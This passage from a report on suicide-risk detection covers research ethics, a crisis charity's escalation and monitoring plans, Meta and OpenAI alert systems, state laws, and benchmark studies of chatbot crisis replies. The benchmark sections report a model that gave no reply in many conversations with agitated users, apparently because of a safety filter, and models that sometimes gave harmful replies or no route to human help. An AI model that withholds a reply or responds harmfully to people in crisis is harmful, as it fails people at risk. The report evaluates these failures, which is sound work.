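The appendix lists every paper, so expert evaluators can be counted by year. They appear in five of 50 papers from 2020 to 2023, 14 of 36 from 2024 and 25 of 49 from 2025. That is a large improvement, but the analysis does not connect it to a review requirement. Many newer papers concern chatbots and simulated therapy, where somebody has to read the output to judge it, whereas a classifier can be scored against existing labels. The count leaves out clinicians who only helped to label data or design a tool.

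Arnaout and colleagues conclude that the field pays too little attention to safety and equity, but they did not count how many of the 135 papers tested either. Their evidence comes from five case studies, which they chose partly for rigour, and most of these lacked an explicit safety or fairness evaluation. The clearest exception is the Mental Health America tool, whose developers adapted it for teenagers, filtered out unsafe suggestions and let users report any that got through. Users flagged 0.65% of the content, which Arnaout and colleagues take as confirmation that the filters worked, although a distressed person may close the page without reporting anything.

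They also sorted a random sample of 60 papers by maturity. About two thirds were exploratory, the rest had reached validation with experts or users, and none had been deployed. An exploratory study doesn't need a trial in a clinic, so some of the gaps are reasonable. The gaps become serious if someone puts the tool into use based on that study.

### What researchers describe in interviews

Interviews can show where researchers learn their habits, which counts of disclosures can't. For *Investigating the Data Management and Practices of Computing Researchers in the Mental Health Space*, Eickman interviewed six people at American universities in early 2025. None of them named a review board or other institutional policy as their main source of guidance on handling data. They had learned mostly from supervisors, colleagues and published papers, and one from an internship at an electronic health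 records company. Another said some of their precautions came from past mistakes and criticism of earlier studies.

Review boards influenced some decisions, but not consistently. One researcher believed that the board's rules barred the team from giving participants' data to GPT, but later worked on a project that ran people's mood diaries through a language model. Another, whose project combined public and private data, thought the team could probably have skipped its precautions if all the data had been public.

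Eickman also compared the interviews with papers by five of the participants. Four papers had a statement about board approval, two gave a full account of data handling, and one had a separate ethics section. In every case Eickman learned more from talking to the researchers than from reading their papers, which supports the suspicion that counts like Ajmani's miss some good practice. But Eickman interviewed only six people, some recruited through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

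If researchers copy what they read, a published ethics section may influence later teams more than the team that wrote it. A vague section then does some harm, because newcomers may take it as the standard.

### Compulsory statements and checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper in 2020 to include a statement on its broader impacts and replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied a sample of the 2020 statements. Ajmani and colleagues cite that study as evidence that such discussions are often perfunctory, and say it is unclear whether the requirement led to more meaningful engagement.

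The organisers now reject any paper submitted without the checklist, according to the instructions printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Researchers answer each question with yes, no or "NA" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers consider the answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper. Because every paper must include a completed checklist, the completion rate doesn't show how carefully researchers thought about the questions.

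Answers to a conference's ethics questions can be empty or frank, sometimes in the same paper. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, justifies its claim to comply with the conference's code of ethics only by repeating it, "Our research conforms to the NeurIPS code of ethics." In the next answer, the researchers acknowledge that they did not address any negative effects of their work. This is more useful, since a reviewer could ask them to add the discussion. Statistical methods may have few harms to discuss, and one paper can't show how researchers usually answer. But a paper on a suicide detector needs more than two sentences on who the tool could harm.

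### Box-ticking and the right to stop

The usual objection to checklists is that people learn to complete them without thinking. The best account of this worry comes from 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies, the kind of people who would have to use one, in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Madaio, Stark and colleagues interviewed 14 people, drafted a checklist, and revised it over two rounds of workshops.

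Several participants feared that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of following steps. One recalled that people had wrongly treated security checklists as proof that their software was secure. Others expected teams to game any numerical target, particularly where managers get rewarded for appearing to do the right thing. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out fixed thresholds and wrote items that call for discussion, such as scrutinising a planned system for harm to particular groups.

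Other participants made the case for checklists. Fairness work in their companies depended on whoever cared enough to raise it, and those people risked a reputation as troublemakers. One wanted everybody to have a "big red button", a term from software security, that they could press without it being a problem. A written step helps a junior employee who has doubts, because it makes stopping to check part of the job. One participant said this had already happened with accessibility for disabled people, where teams once released products despite known problems but now held them back.

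The people in those workshops predicted how a checklist would work, and nobody measured whether it changed a product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, examined how 13 practitioners from seven organisations adapted the checklist to their own work. Adapting it took effort that their employers did not recognise, but it could help a team agree on what fairness meant. Under one item, teams that can't reduce a harm should document why and consider aborting. That supports a right to stop in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the item to stop.

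The 2024 paper describes a team that reused its documentation template for a second, apparently similar dataset, and so left out sections that turned out to matter for the new data. The charity could easily make the same mistake by copying its datasheet from one yearly rebuild to the next.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews, found that practitioners generally knew about fairness but often gave it lower priority than deadlines, missing features or the model's performance. This gives a reason to expect staff who lack time to complete an ethics checklist as a formality, since it adds work to the same schedule unless a manager also moves the deadline.

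Boyd's datasheet experiment is the strongest evidence that documents can prompt thought, but it doesn't show that the engineers would have stopped a project.

There is better evidence on checklists in surgery, where studies have measured deaths. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a World Health Organization checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after they adopted surgical checklists, and found no significant fall in deaths. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part in a study, while Ontario was encouraging every hospital to adopt a checklist. The different results suggest that how an organisation introduces a checklist may matter as much as what is on it, though neither study was a randomised trial.

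The objection and the reply are therefore both plausible, and which one applies probably depends on whether somebody can stop the work. In the charity's project, any team member should be able to pause the work by citing one of the written stop conditions, and only the review panel should be able to restart it. A night-shift counsellor could then pause the project without having to persuade its leader.

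### Effects on harm

None of these studies measured whether an ethics statement, checklist or board review reduced harm to the people whose words are in the data or the people a model flags. Published papers can't show how often boards prevented harm by refusing a dangerous study, because refused studies don't get published. Careful teams may also be more likely to seek review, which would make review look effective even if it changed nothing.

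John Ayers and colleagues showed how often searching for a quoted tweet leads back to a participant. A useful and fairly easy study would repeat that search on papers published before and after a conference introduced an ethics requirement, and compare the results with those from a conference that introduced none. This would measure participants' exposure rather than injury, but exposure is a much closer measure of harm than what a paper says in its ethics section.

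Effects on people who are flagged are harder to study, because the organisation that runs the detector holds the records. The charity could start by logging every objection reviewers raise, what the team changed in response, and what happened afterwards to waiting times, missed cases and complaints. It should record refusals and abandoned versions too. If the log shows after two or three years that reviewers' objections never led to a change, the charity should redesign the process.

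## What happens after a message is flagged

A flag helps a texter only if somebody acts on it. Escalation can fail even when the model is right, because the reviewer may be busy, the reply may leave out something important, or the police may arrive when a conversation would have been enough.

### From a score to an action

At the charity, a flagged conversation should go through five steps:

1. Within seconds, the model puts the conversation in one of three bands and moves it up the queue. The band is a guess about urgency, so the charity should never pass it to a doctor, a parent or the police.
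2. A counsellor opens the conversation, reads it and asks about suicide directly, using the Columbia questions. For the top band this should happen within five minutes.
3. The counsellor matches the response to what the texter says. If the texter mentions a method, a plan or an attempt, the shift supervisor joins. Only the supervisor can call emergency services without the texter's agreement.
4. When the chat ends, the counsellor records the model's version and band, the grade after asking, what they did and when.
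5. The texter can ask what happened and why, and can challenge it. A manager who took no part in the decision should reply within ten working days.

The response depends on what the counsellor finds, so people the model missed get the same help once a counsellor reaches them. *Beyond the Flag* assigns a clinical response to each of its four severity levels, and the table adapts those responses for a text line. The times in the table are proposals.

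| What the counsellor finds | Who acts | How quickly | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Counsellor | During the chat | Advice and details of services |
| Thoughts of suicide without a plan | Counsellor | During the chat | Support, a written safety plan, an offer of follow-up |
| A method in mind, or access to one | Counsellor and supervisor | Supervisor joins within five minutes | Agree how to put the method out of reach, arrange a clinical assessment the same day |
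| An attempt under way or about to happen | Supervisor | At once | Emergency services, with the texter's agreement if possible, while the counsellor keeps talking |

An appeal can correct a record that wrongly describes someone as suicidal, though it can't undo a visit from the police. It may also be a legal right in the EU, where people can contest decisions that software makes alone and that affect them significantly. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 credit-scoring case that a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Someone's place in a crisis queue might also count as one.

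### How many reviewers the charity needs

Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example are one month's traffic. The model would then raise about 1,300 flags a month, or 43 a day. If six arrive in the busiest hour and a separate reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take half an hour in total. But because flags arrive at random, a standard queueing formula predicts that half of them would have to wait if there were only one reviewer, and that the average wait across all flags would be five minutes. With two reviewers, one flag in ten would wait and the average would fall to about 20 seconds.

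Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes five or six full-time staff, allowing for leave. Adding a second reviewer for six hours every evening brings the total to about seven. They would have only 108 hours of reading to do each month, and a texter would still have to wait for a counsellor after the review.

The charity doesn't need separate reviewers, because the counsellor who opens the chat can check the flag and start helping at the same time. If 20 conversations are under way and each lasts 45 minutes, one ends roughly every two minutes, so a flagged texter would wait about three minutes. On a quiet night with four counsellors, all busy, the next might not be free for 11 minutes, so the supervisor should take the chat.

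The company can't have the same people check flags and talk to users. If its million conversations were one day's traffic, spending two minutes on each flag would take about 225 people a full shift every day, leaving them no time to talk to users.

### Recognising distress and responding well

In the company's product, a chatbot writes the reply to a flagged message, so the quality of the reply matters as much as the quality of the detector. Two recent tests score recognition and response separately.

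*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also approved a checklist of what a good reply should do, averaging about ten items. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply met each item. Their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

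The best model met 88.4% of the checklist by weight, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' example replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist as they wrote, so the gap doesn't measure how much better a human would do.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
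| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer row deserves little weight. The software that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer item in every one, and the clinicians agreed only weakly on whether a reply had met it (kappa 0.27).

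In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item on recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item on resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that 77% of the replies named a crisis line or emergency service. In 5.5% of the cases the model offered no route to human help at any point, and in the others its advice was usually incomplete or too general. If the 5.5% figure holds for the cases they didn't examine, about one recognised crisis in 50 got no referral at all.

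The 35.3% may also be a little harsh, because the judges scored only the last reply in each conversation. In about a fifth of the longer cases among the 200, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but not in its last reply. A person can scroll back to find a phone number, though someone in crisis may not.

More worryingly, models did little better as the danger grew, scoring 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. Longer replies also scored higher. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, which few people in crisis will read, compared with 320 across all the models. Adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. The three highest-scoring models belong to Meta, which owns a large stake in Scale AI, although a panel of entirely different judges produced almost the same ranking.

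Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, took 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets. One model labelled each message as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. Five models then replied to each message, and another model call scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) on a scale that psychologists and people with lived experience helped write.

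Across all messages, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These averages are low partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. For messages about self-harm, the range was 1.2% to 17.5%. Less severe failures were more common. About 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies to suicidal messages scored near the middle of the scale, meaning they showed care but left out key safety steps. DistressBench shows the same pattern. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

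GPT-4o mini sorted the messages, judged the replies and was also one of the five models tested. It gave its own replies the lowest average score, so the scores don't seem to be biased in its favour. Its use as both sorter and judge is a bigger problem. If it mistook a veiled suicidal message for an ordinary one, it would have judged the reply by the standard for ordinary conversation, and could have given full marks to a reply that missed the crisis. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets*, the project's data page, warns against using the data alone to make real triage decisions.

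### What Meta does

In 2017, Facebook began using software to look for suicidal posts. The software passes posts to trained reviewers, who can send the author details of support services or, if the danger looks imminent, contact emergency services. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 visits by police or other emergency responders in one month, and said that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as others.

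Meta's referrals to emergency services have grown. Becker's Hospital Review quotes an early annual figure of about 3,500 people, and Social Media Today quotes a more recent figure from Meta of over 19,000 referrals worldwide in a year. These figures count how often the company called for help. They don't show how many of the people were in danger or how they fared afterwards.

Facebook did not at first use its software for detecting suicidal posts in the European Union. According to Fortune (2017), an executive attributed this to "sensitivities" and declined to discuss them. Becker's Hospital Review attributes it to strict privacy law. Facebook partly lifted the exclusion in November 2020, when it announced that the software would look for EU posts that probably broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, and make them less visible (Facebook, 2020). But Instagram's *An important step towards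 better protecting our community in Europe* acknowledged that, without the full system, it was harder to connect people to local organisations and emergency services. The company could therefore automatically make a suicidal post less visible while being less able to help the person who wrote it. If privacy was the reason for the exclusion, this compromise was odd, because the software still scanned the posts.

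Meta extended the approach to its chatbot in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), parents who use Instagram's supervision tools will learn if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. The company is also building a way to alert first responders. A person reviews every flagged conversation before an alert goes out, according to the ABC programme Good Morning America, and where a teenager's intent is unclear, Meta will "err on the side of caution", which means more false alarms. For most families a false alarm means an awkward conversation, but for a teenager distressed about a violent parent, even a correct alert could be dangerous. Meta should let its reviewers withhold an alert in such cases and offer another adult or service instead.

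### What OpenAI does

ChatGPT is trained to respond supportively to users in distress and give them the number of a crisis line. In 2025 OpenAI also began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Short "safety summaries" can now carry warning signs from one conversation into the next.

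The alerts to other people work differently for teenagers and adults. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive one when there are signs of acute distress. Adults can choose a contact themselves, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes:

1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
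3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in. It contains no transcript.

ChatGPT's opt-in contact feature has a better design than Samaritans Radar, because the user picks the recipient and knows about the alert. But few people may have set it up by the time they need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user heard nothing about the feature, and that the voice version at first said it didn't exist. OpenAI said that adoption was good but gave no numbers. People in support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside wanted a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe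 they are a burden, so they may not want to name anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in the chatbot but not in her therapist, parents or best friend, so an opt-in contact would probably not have helped her.

An hour is also too long for somebody who has already started an attempt, but checking everyone faster would take a very large staff. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the roughly 1.35 million people a week who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI would need about 3,000 full-time reviewers, not counting the time spent on false alarms.

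OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Two months later, it reported that its newest model behaved as intended over 95% of the time in a set of difficult long conversations. Clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so such scores partly depend on who does the rating.

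The child-safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Its parental alerts also failed, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. An alert can fail because the software missed the message, a reviewer rejected it or nobody had linked the accounts. OpenAI should publish how many alerts fail at each stage, since each failure needs a different remedy.

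### Police welfare checks

In a welfare check, police or other first responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. The argument for letting a platform request one is that a person whose suicide attempt is under way may die without it. Meta says that its alerts have saved lives.

The argument against sending police is that the visit can itself do harm. *The Washington Post* counted at least 178 cases from 2019 to 2021 in which US police shot and killed someone they had been called to help. Visits can also lead to detention. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a Facebook alert that brought Mumbai police to a young man's home with the power to authorise psychiatric intervention against his will.

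The response to a flagged message depends largely on whether anyone has spoken to the person first. Counsellors on the US 988 crisis line can ask about a plan and agree on a safer course, and fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. A platform's reviewer usually has only the text. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, although it might refer people who threatened others. This policy avoids unwanted police visits, but it leaves nobody to send help to a user who describes an attempt in progress and won't call anyone.

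Ideally, a platform connects the user to a crisis counsellor, who can then decide whether to call emergency services. The charity already works this way. If its supervisor has to call, they should request an ambulance, or a mental-health team where one exists, and describe what the texter said.

### State laws on chatbots and therapy

US states have started to regulate both chatbots that people confide in and AI in therapy. These five laws took effect between May 2025 and January 2026:

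| State | Whom it covers | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | Keep and publish a protocol on suicidal content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service; report every year from July 2027 |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind them that they aren't talking to a human |
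| Illinois | Therapists and anyone offering therapy | No AI therapy; no AI detection of emotions or mental states; written consent before using AI on recorded sessions |
| Nevada (AB 406) | AI providers and mental-health professionals | No claims that AI can provide professional mental-health care; professionals may use it for administrative work |
| Utah (HB 452) | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Disclose that the user is talking to AI; don't sell users' health information |

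California's law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. *Beyond the Flag* treats such laws as a reason to grade the severity of ideation. That would be good practice, but the duty to refer is the same for a passing thought as for a plan, so a company could probably comply with a detector that only gives a yes-or-no result.

The annual reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and include the number of referrals each operator made. That number will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose detector flags thousands of jokes will report many referrals, while one whose detector misses most people at risk will report few and may appear to have safer users. The state should also ask for a clinician-reviewed sample of unflagged conversations, with a count of the missed cases.

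The Illinois law is much stricter. It bans detecting emotions or mental states even with a client's written consent, so it would probably rule out a suicide-risk detector in therapy sessions. It might also rule out the scale that Steffen Eberhardt's team built to measure patients' engagement. The ban protects clients from unreliable readings of their feelings, but it makes no exception for a tool that has passed a good trial.

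The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use of AI and requires human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring. A crisis line's ranking model could fall into this category, so a charity that operates in the EU should get legal advice before using one.

### Monitoring after release

The silent trial tests the model on conversations from one period. Its performance can drift afterwards, meaning that it gets worse as the texters, their language or their problems change. This could happen if a new slang phrase for suicide appears or a partnership brings in many more teenagers.

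The simplest check is to count the flags each week. With 2,500 conversations a week, the charity should expect about 325 flags, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 275 or above 375. A count outside that range needs an explanation, but a count inside it is only weak evidence that the model is working as expected, because the model could be missing more people and raising more false alarms at the same time.

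Counsellors' grades provide a better check. In a month with 1,000 at-risk texters, the model should flag about 850 and would rarely flag fewer than 815 by chance. But counsellors now see the model's band before they grade, and may grade a "high" chat more severely as a result. The model would then seem to improve when it hadn't. Each month, a supervisor should regrade 100 random chats, including some that the model did not flag, without seeing the band or the first grade.

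The team also has to test again whenever the model changes, including after the yearly rebuild and after any update by an outside supplier, which may arrive without notice. In DistressBench, one commercial model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that checked only for harmful replies would have counted each missing reply as a success.

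OpenAI runs a standard set of safety tests before each release, and in 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. It warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions change. The charity can avoid this problem by keeping one set of test messages fixed and updating a second set every year.

Staff should file an incident report when:

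- someone comes to serious harm after the model ranked them low
- emergency services visit a person who was not in danger
- a conversation or a score reaches someone who should not have it
- the model stops scoring messages or gives blank results

The supervisor should send the report to the project's leader and data protection officer within a day, and the review panel should see it within a week. Under the GDPR, the charity has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a leak that puts people at risk. If the model is a medical device, its maker must also report serious incidents to the regulator.

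Before the model goes live, the charity should write down the conditions for switching it off. The charity should switch it off if it flags fewer than 80% of at-risk texters in a month, if texters in any group large enough to measure wait longer than they did when messages were answered in order of arrival, or if the ranking may have caused a death or serious injury. If there is a fault in the scoring, the model should be switched off within ten minutes.

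Any shift supervisor should be able to switch the model off immediately, but only the review panel should be able to switch it back on. While the model is off, the queue would return to order of arrival, except that anyone who answered yes to the question each texter sees first, about suicidal thoughts, would move to the front. This is the same question that the team compared with the model earlier. Staff should practise running a shift this way every few months, so that supervisors don't hesitate to turn the model off on a busy night.
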